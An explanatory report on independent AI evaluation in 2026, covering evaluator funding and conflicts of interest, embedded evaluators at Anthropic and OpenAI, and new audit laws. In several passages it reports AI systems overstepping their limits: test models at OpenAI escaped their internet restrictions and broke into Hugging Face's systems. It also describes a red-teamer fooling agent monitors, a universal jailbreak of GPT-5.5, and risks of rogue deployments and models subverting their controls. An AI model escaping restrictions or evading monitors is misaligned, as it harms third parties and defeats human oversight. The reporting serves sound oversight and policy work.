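In February 2026, METR began a pilot study of this internal use. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part voluntarily, and the results appeared in May as METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The study had four main steps:

1. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited written reasoning. It also shared non-public information about what the models could do and how its staff used and monitored them.
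2. METR combined this with its own tests and public evidence, and wrote a private report for each company.
3. Each company decided which of its non-public information METR could publish. It could have details removed or made anonymous.
4. METR wrote the public report and sent the companies a draft a week before publication. It made small changes in response to their comments but did not need their approval.

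METR concluded that the companies' internal agents could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made it very hard to find or shut down.

The study gave METR much more freedom than it had in 2023. METR saw models that the companies were using internally, and no company could block the public report. But Anthropic could still edit the summaries that METR later wrote about Claude Mythos 5.1 and 5.2 that autumn.

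Any of the companies could also leave without public notice at any point before it approved the use of its information. Four companies finished the study, but readers can't tell whether a fifth began it, disliked its private report and withdrew.

METR was unusually open about why it allowed this. It wrote that its work depends on strong working relationships with companies, and that this dependence had affected the study's design and smaller decisions. METR set a "relatively high bar" for objecting when a company wanted something removed. It left out some unflattering claims that it could not firmly support and that had little bearing on its conclusions. It also tried to avoid inviting comparisons between the companies.

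Some of these choices would be sensible for any evaluator, since nobody should publish accusations they can't support. But because the report avoided comparisons, a bank choosing between two companies' agents could not use it to find out which company monitored its agents better, and the company with the weakest monitoring faced less pressure to improve it.

METR stood by its conclusions. It said the companies had removed nothing else important to those conclusions, except where the report noted it. Readers have to trust METR's judgement on this because they can't see what was removed. One reader commented under the summary that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluator".

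The study's effects are harder to judge. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), written for its donors, names no fix that a company made because of the study. The most specific finding came from the three weeks at Anthropic, where the METR employee played a misbehaving AI and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. A monitor that could also read the employee's notes would have caught the attempt almost immediately. This gave Anthropic a practical reason to keep monitoring its agents' written reasoning, which serves much the same purpose as those notes.

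### Testing conditions in 2026

Two months after the report, evaluators described more ordinary working conditions to Axios. Its article *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reports that some testers had far less time with new models than before, in some cases days instead of weeks. They often shared a single connection to the model with other testers and soon reached its usage limit.

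Short testing periods and shared access make rare failures easier to miss. If a company allows 1,000 test runs a day and five organisations share them equally, each organisation can do 2,000 runs in ten days. That gives it about an 86 percent chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in 1,000 runs. In three days it can do only 600 runs, and its chance falls to about 45 percent.

Rising costs were another problem. As models improve, testers need longer and harder tasks, which use more computing power. EquiStamp, a company that evaluates AI, received a request to build a harder version of a popular hacking test, in which models would have to exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. Its chief executive, Chris Canal, said that EquiStamp would have to buy information about such flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. A test with 20 of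 these flaws would cost $1 million to $2 million, not including the cost of running it.

Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, blamed these conditions on the work being voluntary. Because companies choose whether to give access to private models, Chan told Axios, "you have to stay on their good side". An evaluator given only three days for a test may not complain publicly for fear of being refused access next time.

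Chan's explanation fits the costs less well than it fits the short deadlines and shared connections, which companies control. Unpublished software flaws would be just as expensive if a law guaranteed access, although a company that wanted better tests could help pay for them.

Companies' worries about security also have some basis. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and had later probed its systems, though it believes they reached no sensitive information.

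Marius Hobbhahn, who leads Apollo Research, argues for testing models while companies are still training them, mainly because a badly behaved model could do harm before its release. Earlier tests would also give evaluators more time before launch, but companies would have to share models even sooner than they do now.

Voluntary access also has critics outside the evaluators. In *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026), Henry Papadatos, the executive director of SaferAI, welcomed the companies' efforts to be more transparent but said that they were "only based on their goodwill" and that this was not sufficient.

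### Whether evaluators should charge

Not every evaluator thinks refusing fees is the best way to stay independent. Apollo generally asks the organisations it works for to pay a fair market rate. Transluce, a nonprofit that builds tools for overseeing AI, takes a position between Apollo's and METR's.

| | METR | Transluce | Apollo Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fees from AI companies | Refuses them | Allows them with disclosure, but had done no paid evaluations by November 2026 | Generally asks for the market rate |
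| Donations from AI companies' employees | Refuses them from employees of frontier companies | Accepts them; they made up 38 percent of its revenue in 2025 | Not mentioned in its published norms |
| Free use of models | Accepts it | Allows it with disclosure | Not mentioned in its published norms |

Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluation should develop as larger, established industries have. Fees make the companies that profit from the models pay for testing. They also let an evaluator hire more people as demand grows, without first persuading a donor that the work matters.

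Apollo has rules to limit its clients' influence. It refuses work where payment depends on the result, and it accepts no other grants or investments from organisations it evaluates. It also keeps anyone with a financial interest in a company off the evaluation of that company.

Even with such rules, an evaluator with four clients paying equal fees would lose a quarter of its income if one left, and might soften a report to avoid that.

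Apollo was under contract to Anthropic when it warned against using the early version of Claude Opus 4, a harsher recommendation than most unpaid evaluators have made in public. This shows that a paid evaluator can deliver very unwelcome news. But one case isn't enough to tell how often fees affect a report, especially since clients keep some reports private.

Donations can create a similar dependence. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* discloses that Transluce received 32 percent of its 2025 revenue from Anthropic employees and another 6 percent from OpenAI employees. They gave as individuals, without conditions. Even so, Transluce would lose almost a third of its income if Anthropic's employees stopped giving, and some of them may own shares that a critical report could devalue. METR avoids this problem by refusing such gifts.

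### Pressure on an evaluator that doesn't charge

METR's critics think it still depends too much on the industry. Gyges (2026) points out in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that tokens are the main product AI companies sell, so an evaluator that accepts free tokens is accepting something worth money. METR could answer this objection by using its donations to buy tokens for public models, but it would still need companies' permission to use unreleased models.

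Gyges also examines where METR's donors get their money. METR's recent funding includes $10 million from a RAND programme funded by Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic organisation. Gyges writes that Coefficient Giving's main funders have invested in Anthropic. Gyges suspects that everyone understood Coefficient Giving's money would end up at METR, but admits having no proof.

In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) sees a wider pattern in which billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund the charities that fund the evaluators. Bak-Coleman asks how people would react if charities funded by BP and Shell investors paid for environmental inspectors.

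The comparison is a good reason for donors to disclose their investments, but it doesn't show that METR has changed a finding to please a donor. METR's defence in *Why donate?* is that it relies on a wide range of independent donors. Donors could also push it in the opposite direction. Many people who fund research on loss of control over AI already believe the danger is serious, and they may be readier to fund an evaluator whose results seem to confirm it.

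In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's computer systems during a safety test, and METR investigated. Curi reports that one of the lead outside investigators was married to Paul Christiano, who has since joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. A METR spokesperson said Christiano joined after the investigation ended. AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the field has always been small, and that people who have worked at frontier companies are well suited to evaluating their models.

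Bak-Coleman quotes a sensible test for such cases from METR's conflict-of-interest policy. Staff write down the full details of a possible conflict and ask whether a reasonable outsider who read them would trust the assessment materially less. METR says it reduces conflicts where it can and discloses the rest in its reports.

Bak-Coleman (2026) found in a follow-up post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, that one evaluator on METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic had been in talks with Anthropic about a job. METR disclosed the talks. Under the AEF-1 standard, which METR helped develop, it could still answer "No" on whether any evaluator also worked for the company, because the standard covers current jobs but not job offers or recent employment. The economist Tom Cunningham worked on the *Frontier Risk Report* after leaving OpenAI, and METR's AEF-1 checklist for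 that report did not mention his earlier job.

Many readers would probably trust an assessment less if they knew one of its authors was hoping to work for the company being assessed. This conflict can arise however an evaluator is funded, because AI companies can offer its staff higher pay. Medical journals deal with the same problem by asking authors about past as well as present interests, and the scientific journal *PNAS* asks about the previous four years. METR could adopt a similar rule without losing any access.

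METR's dependence on companies for access is harder to fix. It has acknowledged making concessions in the *Frontier Risk Report* to protect its relationships with companies, although none of them was paying it. Refusing fees gives METR one less reason to please a company, since it can still pay its staff if the company stops cooperating. But it would have much less to evaluate without that company's models and records. METR has had more access to lose since October 2026, when Anthropic began giving a METR team employee-like access.

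## Evaluators embedded inside Anthropic and OpenAI

METR's new access to Anthropic resulted partly from a failure at OpenAI. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing internally got around the restrictions on their internet access and broke into the live systems behind the model-sharing site Hugging Face. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, later spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating what the models had done.

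*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* notes that the investigators could not question the model involved or look directly at data from the relevant systems. They also had more material than they had time to read, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

Ordinary pre-deployment testing would not have prevented the breach. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that evaluators usually receive a nearly finished model shortly before release, but the trouble began much earlier in development. Apollo adds that many risks depend as much on a company's monitoring and procedures as on the model. An outsider who receives only the model can't check that monitoring or those procedures.

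### The September pledges

An embedded evaluator is an outside evaluator who works within a company, usually in its offices, with access to some of its internal systems, records and staff. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding evaluators whether or not its rivals did. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then promised "employee-like access" on September 12, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support.

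Anthropic also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies promised to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. That promise is easier to keep than Altman's, because a company could keep it by having an outside firm test finished models, without showing anyone its internal records.

Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI presented its later agreements with evaluators as fulfilling the Accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements, since nobody was forcing OpenAI to admit evaluators, but thought they fell short of what Altman had promised.

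### The evaluators' five conditions

On September 18, more than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations responded to the pledges with an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The signatories included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, as well as staff from METR, Transluce and SecureBio. People at those three organisations knew what evaluators need, but they also stood to benefit from better terms. The letter sets five conditions:

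1. **Independence:** Evaluators have full editorial control and disclose conflicts of interest. The company does not own or govern them, do other significant business with them, or make any payment depend on what they find.
2. **Different viewpoints:** The company embeds several organisations with expertise in different risks, and lets them say where they disagree with each other or with its staff.
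3. **Transparency:** Evaluators publish their methods, findings and terms, and can speak promptly to the company's board. The company can redact information only for a limited time, and only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety.
4. **Protection from retaliation:** Evaluators who reach unflattering conclusions have reasonable protection from lawsuits and can be confident of keeping their funding.
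5. **Access:** Evaluators can use the same systems, data and offices as senior employees who do similar risk assessments, and can talk to relevant staff candidly and one to one. The company can make exceptions for data belonging to customers and other third parties.

The signatories wanted the industry to standardise and enforce conditions like these. They cited AEF-1, the forum's existing standard for the terms of an outside evaluation, as an example. AEF-1 gives evaluators a common way to disclose the conditions they worked under, but the company still decides which conditions to offer.

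### METR and Accenture at Anthropic

Anthropic announced on October 15 that it had begun giving METR employee-like access. Six METR staff received company equipment and a workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). The Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that they can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and that Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis. Anthropic can still require some redactions.

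METR had worked under much weaker terms until then. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have blocked the review's publication, but it didn't, and it redacted nothing.

METR's most prominent work at Anthropic came out on November 5. It examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research, which matters because models that build better models could advance faster than anyone can test them. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it from August 12 to October 29, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), so most of the work preceded the October announcement. METR held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power,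 staffing and the use of AI. As usual, it accepted free tokens but no payment.

METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate is uncertain, as different analyses of the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, and including other developers' models lowered the result to 1.4. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI.

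Access to private documents let METR check Anthropic's public claims. In its public report in August, Anthropic acknowledged a considerable speed-up from AI, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version that METR read. In that version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and it considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

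The difference between 1.97 and 2 is trivial, but a reader of the public report could have assumed that the figure was well below 2. METR also questioned a more important judgement, about whether Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early warning threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of July 15 were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the threshold.

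Readers could not check most of METR's reasoning, however. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. That concern is reasonable because publishing methods for speeding up AI research could worsen the problem METR was studying. METR was free to give its main conclusions, say that Anthropic had made redactions, and list the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

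Anthropic also has a much larger arrangement with the consulting company Accenture, whose specialist AI business, Faculty, will lead work on red teaming, alignment and safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for such evaluations, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Anthropic's share would average at least $200 million a year, nearly three times the $71 million in commitments that METR announced in August.

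### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced its own programme on November 16 in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It had already let one employee each from METR and Redwood Research spend three weeks attacking its system for monitoring misbehaving agents, in which they found several new weaknesses. The new agreements cover four organisations:

| Evaluator | What it examines | Staff and time | Payment from OpenAI |
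|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their own training or controls | Six people for four months | Unclear, but Apollo generally charges the market rate |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Unclear | Unclear |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Unclear | None, under METR's policy |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks from early December | None, but OpenAI covers computing costs |

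Reinforcement learning trains a model by strengthening behaviour that earns a high score, so it can teach the model to cheat if cheating scores well. METR will be able to test versions of the model saved during the training run and read records of what they did. It can set its own priorities within the agreed limits. METR and OpenAI have also provisionally agreed on another test of the company's monitoring.

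Apollo will check four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert their controls, that demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not tried it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal any attempt. For the early part of this work, OpenAI will provide what Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls "scoped" access to unreleased models, training data and records of suspicious behaviour. The project is much larger than METR's assessment of Anthropic, which took about 28 person-weeks. Six people working full time for four months would do about 100.

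Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of an embedded evaluator's terms. Transluce's staff will see the unedited reasoning of a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They can ask for more access during the project, and OpenAI will decide whether to grant it. Transluce plans to publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. The two organizations intend to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details.

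Goodfire's role is different because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, who will use its findings to improve their models. Goodfire also plans to publish what it learns. Mowshowitz thought the arrangement looked much like contract work. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire turned it down.

### How the arrangements compare with the five conditions

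METR is close to fully independent of both Anthropic and OpenAI, since neither pays it for its work. The main exception is the METR evaluator who had discussed a job with Anthropic, which METR disclosed. Transluce is also unpaid and has editorial control of its report, although OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends.

Accenture and Goodfire fit the condition less well. Accenture earns money by helping businesses and governments adopt AI, so it has a commercial interest in them trusting it. If part of Anthropic's $1 billion goes to Accenture in fees, it will also have a valuable client to lose. Goodfire showed some independence by refusing to sell itself to OpenAI, but it may expect another offer.

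Anthropic and OpenAI each use several organisations. Anthropic works with METR, Accenture and SecureBio, and is in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. Anthropic's evaluators cover a wider range of subjects, because SecureBio specialises in biology while OpenAI's first agreements all concern alignment and safeguards. But three of OpenAI's evaluators will look for related kinds of misbehaviour using different evidence, so readers may be able to compare their conclusions.

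Neither company fully meets the transparency condition. In the November assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a much broader right than the letter allows. OpenAI can ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public information. Both evaluators can say whether redactions affected their conclusions. Apollo's terms are slightly stronger, since OpenAI may not request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable.

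OpenAI's agreement with Transluce also bans publication of any result about a model that only OpenAI's staff use. If Transluce found that a released model deceived its supervisors in 1 percent of tests and an internal model did so in 10 percent, the public would learn only the lower figure. This is a serious gap because the programme followed a breach by models OpenAI was testing internally.

OpenAI does better on access to the board. Transluce will send its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and can take disputes there. The committee would see both figures in the example, but it could tell OpenAI's customers about the higher one only if the company cooperated or the committee itself decided to publish.

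OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) describes this as one of seven principles. Such a delay is normal for security flaws, and it is compatible with the letter as long as it has an end date.

METR and Transluce don't depend on fees from either company, but they can still lose access in retaliation for their findings. Transluce's published terms include no promise by OpenAI not to sue. Transluce also hopes for a fuller assessment in 2027, which gives it a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI. Accenture and any other paid evaluator could lose both income and access.

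Anthropic's October access terms come close to what the signatories wanted, at least for METR, but OpenAI's do not. Transluce says its own access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

### Approved contacts and missing messages

Much of the criticism of OpenAI's programme concerns who the evaluators can talk to. Apollo has a list of employees OpenAI approved in advance. If anyone else approaches its team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees at all.

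Von Arx also objected that none of them could read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. "They tell you what you're missing," Von Arx said of employees. An evaluator can request a document only if they know it exists, and they may learn that from a passing remark. Former OpenAI safety researchers also found the conditions unacceptable, according to Mowshowitz.

Apollo faces a further restriction on what it can publish. Suppose an engineer tells its team that a monitoring system was switched off for a weekend. Apollo has three options:

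- It can look for proof, such as a gap in the system's records, and publish what it establishes independently.
- It can ask OpenAI for an attestation, a formal statement confirming what the engineer said.
- If OpenAI declines, it can tell readers so and explain how this limits its conclusions, but it cannot publish the engineer's information.

This rule has a sensible purpose, because employees can be mistaken and casual remarks can lack context. But it gives OpenAI the most control over information that isn't written down, such as a manager's spoken instruction to ignore a warning.

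OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations. Its spokesperson, Gaby Raila, said the company expected to "deepen these relationships over time" and share what it learned. OpenAI added that evaluators can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the programme gave evaluators deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models.

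Anthropic also said in September that there were no standards for what embedded evaluators should see. The companies are right that the industry has not agreed on any, but OpenAI already had detailed proposals when it announced its programme. The forum's letter was two months old by then, and AEF-1 was older. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that a company grant every request for information unless it has a specific reason to refuse, and that it tell the evaluator that reason. OpenAI could adopt that rule without waiting for an industry standard.

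One reason to start cautiously is that evaluators in an office may see trade secrets unrelated to their work, and Slack messages can contain customers' data or private matters about staff. A pilot also lets both sides find practical problems before committing to more. OpenAI's promise to deepen access will be easier to judge in early 2027, when Transluce hopes to begin its second assessment.

### Access is not evidence

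Even complete access would not guarantee a useful evaluation. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) makes this argument in its title and asks how to make the companies' commitments produce useful results. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests also matter, according to EconoTimes.

In the investigation of the Hugging Face breach, METR and Redwood had a large amount of material but too few people and too little time to study it properly. At Anthropic, METR had more time and saw much more, but could not show readers most of the evidence that had convinced it. The public therefore has better evidence that an independent group reached a conclusion than that the conclusion is correct.

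Evaluators can make better use of access by testing specific claims. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recommends building assessments around a developer's safety claims and trying to verify or disprove them. Apollo's work at OpenAI follows this approach. For example, records could disprove the claim that models have not tried to subvert their controls during internal use.

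Supporting such a claim is harder. Suppose OpenAI's models have worked through 10 million internal sessions, and evaluators choose 3,000 at random and find no subversion. They could be 95 percent confident that it occurs in fewer than about 1 session in 1,000. (When a random sample of *n* contains no cases, the upper limit is roughly 3 ÷ *n*.) That still allows for up to 10,000 sessions with subversion, and the calculation assumes the evaluators would recognise it when they saw it. A report that said only "we had full access and found no problem" would leave out this uncertainty.

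Apollo also warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if their findings have little influence on a company's decisions. NPR reports that METR's November assessment prompted calls for new regulation, but its effect on Anthropic's own plans is less clear.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Employees need to feel safe talking to evaluators, and a dispute at OpenAI may have made this harder. On October 9, 2026, five weeks before it announced the four agreements, OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

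OpenAI accused the three of a "breach of trust" and said an investigation found they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information. The company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

The researchers disputed this and accused OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. The three wrote in a letter that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

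An outsider can't tell from the two accounts who is right. A company has to be able to act against staff who mishandle secrets, even in conversations with an evaluator it trusts. But if Korbak's account is correct, an employee whose work included talking to METR lost their job over how those conversations went.

Either account gives other employees a reason to be careful. If OpenAI is right, they need to know exactly what they may share, and it is safest not to answer unexpected questions. If the researchers are right, following the rules may not be enough to protect them.

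An approved list could help, because employees on it know that they have permission to talk. But the list doesn't specify what they may say, and Apollo's attestation rule could expose them. If Apollo asks OpenAI to confirm something it heard in conversation, OpenAI learns that somebody said it. If only a few approved contacts work on that subject, managers could probably guess who.

The forum's letter does not solve this problem. It calls for candid conversations with staff, but its protection from retaliation covers evaluators and not the employees who talk to them. A fired employee loses their salary and may struggle to find another job in a small industry, while an evaluator who loses access can do other work for the same employer at the same salary.

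### Researchers without a contract

Most outside testers will never work inside a frontier company. Having METR staff work at Anthropic does not give access, payment or legal protection to the volunteers, academics and bounty hunters who find flaws in public products. A professor studying bias in Claude, for example, still needs an account, which Anthropic can close.

Independent researchers may benefit indirectly from embedded evaluators, who can publish methods that others could try on open-weight models and correct misleading claims that no outsider could check. Transluce's list of granted and refused requests would also show other evaluators what they can reasonably ask for.

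But embedding could also make companies less willing to help other outside researchers. Anthropic already says it lacks the staff to give academics access to unreleased models, and embedded evaluators need staff to vet them, answer their questions and review their reports. A company might also cite its embedded evaluators as a reason to refuse an independent researcher deeper access. The AI Evaluator Forum said embedding should complement broader access for independent researchers, not replace it. Transluce says much the same about its own pilot.

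Embedded evaluators could help more directly by checking how companies treat reports from outsiders. Someone with access to OpenAI's records could count how many flaw reports arrived last year, how many were answered and how many led to a fix. Outsiders can't work out these figures from the public record, and the company could publish them without revealing how any flaw works. The treatment of outside reports is not the stated subject of any of the four assessments at OpenAI.

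## Laws on independent assessment in Illinois, California and the EU

Embedded evaluators, bug bounties and research credits exist because companies chose to offer them. Companies also decide whether the government bodies UK AISI and US CAISI can test a model before release, how long they have to test it and what to do about their findings.

### The dispute over GPT-5.5

When OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, UK AISI considered it the world's most capable model on individual hacking tasks. OpenAI relied on safeguards to stop ordinary users from getting help with attacks, but UK AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak in six hours.

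Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that its outside red teamers had confirmed the launch version blocked every serious jailbreak they had verified. UK AISI could not properly test that version, so the public had only OpenAI's word that the fix worked. Shakeel Hashim, who wrote the article, accepted that the safeguards might be robust but argued that no developer should decide that alone.

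Since then, the US government has added several voluntary measures:

- **August:** The White House finalised a framework for testing models' hacking abilities, as Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, reports. It had still not published the framework in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.
- **September:** Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, list them as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. The headline of an article by Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, indicates how much legal force the promises have.
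- **December:** The six companies agreed to hire outside safety auditors by December 31, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. They also set January dates for control standards and board reviews.

Some testers can now check a fix before launch, as SecureBio did with GPT-6.2 Astra. But OpenAI chose to allow that, and the accord would not have required OpenAI to wait for SecureBio's verdict.

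Government testers can also come under political pressure. The US CAISI is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. It is supposed to be an independent division of the Commerce Department, but its staff were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

### Illinois: compulsory audits from 2028

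In July 2026, Illinois became the first US state to require independent audits of frontier AI companies. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the law otherwise resembles those of California and New York, which require companies to publish safety information but not to hire an auditor.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires audits of companies that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train a model using more than 10^26 calculations. From January 1, 2028, each company must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and hire an auditor every year to check that it has complied.

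The Act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime by a model acting without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping human control.

The audit mainly checks whether the company followed its own framework. The framework must cover ten subjects, including danger thresholds and the use of outside assessors, but the company largely decides what to promise on each. If it promises two weeks of biological testing before each launch and tests one model for only three days, the auditor should report it. If it had promised only three days, the same test would comply, even if three days were too few to find the danger.

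The company chooses and pays its auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor is entitled to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of anything the company published under the Act. The company can require the auditor to read sensitive material on its premises and can restrict note-taking.

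Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It may remove trade secrets and information that could harm security or public safety, but must describe what kind of information it removed and why. The state's emergency management agency and its attorney general also receive the redacted version, and the Act gives them no explicit right to the full report.

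An auditor can recommend changes but can't order them. The attorney general can sue a company that breaks its own framework, for up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, $1 million is 0.2 percent of that revenue. A company could respond to a bad audit by weakening its framework, as long as it published the change and a justification within 30 days.

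### California: approved assessors that no company has to hire

California's SB 813 lets the state designate independent verification organisations, which check AI systems against set criteria. The governor signed the bill on September 9, 2026, and GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the final text. By January 1, 2028, the state's Government Operations Agency must publish criteria for expertise and independence, and procedures for removing organisations that don't meet them.

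The law explicitly does not require any company to hire one of these organisations. The office of Senator McNerney, the bill's author, calls it a "voluntary flexible framework". A company that wants an assessment chooses the organisation and can pay it market rates, but the payment cannot depend on the result. The law does not guarantee the assessor access to models or records, or require the company to act on the findings.

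An early version of the bill gave companies a much stronger reason to take part. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) explains that companies would have been immune from civil lawsuits over harm caused by a certified model. An injured person could have gone without compensation because a private assessor had made a mistake. Under the final law, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a case about harm, so a company can present it in court but can still lose.

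A later version of the bill would have created a state commission to write safety standards, according to a California Assembly analysis. The final law instead has an existing agency consult working groups, which must include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

Connecticut has authorised a smaller, voluntary scheme. The state can select up to five organisations to assess AI systems against its risk standards, and companies whose systems pass can use the result as supporting evidence in civil cases.

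The proposed federal FRONTIER AI Act, introduced in July 2026, would go further than any of the state laws. Kalkar and colleagues report that it would require the largest developers to be assessed every six months by organisations licensed through the Commerce Department. A separate draft, the Great American AI Act, would also require assessments twice a year but would override some state AI laws.

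### The EU: access and protection for selected evaluators

The EU's AI Act sets legal duties for companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) describes one way to meet them. CSET calls the code voluntary, but companies that sign it accept detailed commitments on outside evaluators.

Before releasing a model, a company must have qualified independent evaluators assess it for systemic risks, which are large-scale dangers such as help with biological weapons. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), the company can skip this step if it can't find a suitable evaluator after reasonable efforts, or if the model is as safe as one already shown to be safe.

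The first exception would typically cover a smaller, weaker version of an existing model. It applies only if the company foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause harm and the new model scores no higher on relevant tests, apart from small increases that don't materially add to the risk. The company makes this judgement itself and must justify it to the EU's AI Office.

After release, the company must also give "an adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to:

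- the most capable version on the market
- the version with the fewest safeguards
- both versions' written reasoning, where available.

The same exception for similarly safe models applies. The company publishes criteria for applicants and selects the evaluators. Their queries are free, but the company does not commit to paying them for their time.

The code calls for "appropriate" access to models before release but, as Charnock and colleagues point out, does not specify what that means. They suggest that ordinary prompting may be enough for a minor update, while a large jump in ability calls for a limited view of the model's internals and substantial information about the model. A company could interpret "appropriate" as requiring less access than this.

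The code's protection for evaluators after release is close to the safe harbor that researchers requested in 2024. A company may not take "any legal or technical retaliation" against them for testing a model or publishing what they find, which should rule out both lawsuits and account bans. In return, evaluators must meet five conditions:

1. They do not deliberately disrupt the service without permission.
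2. They do not deliberately misuse users' private data, and they delete any they come across.
3. They do not use their access for anything that seriously endangers the public.
4. They do not use their findings to threaten anyone.
5. They follow the company's published procedure for disclosing flaws.

That procedure may not normally delay publication by more than 30 business days, or about six weeks. But the code allows a longer delay if publication would materially increase a systemic risk, so a company could probably still hold back a working biology jailbreak. One of OpenAI's contract excerpts requires the company's written approval for publication and sets no deadline.

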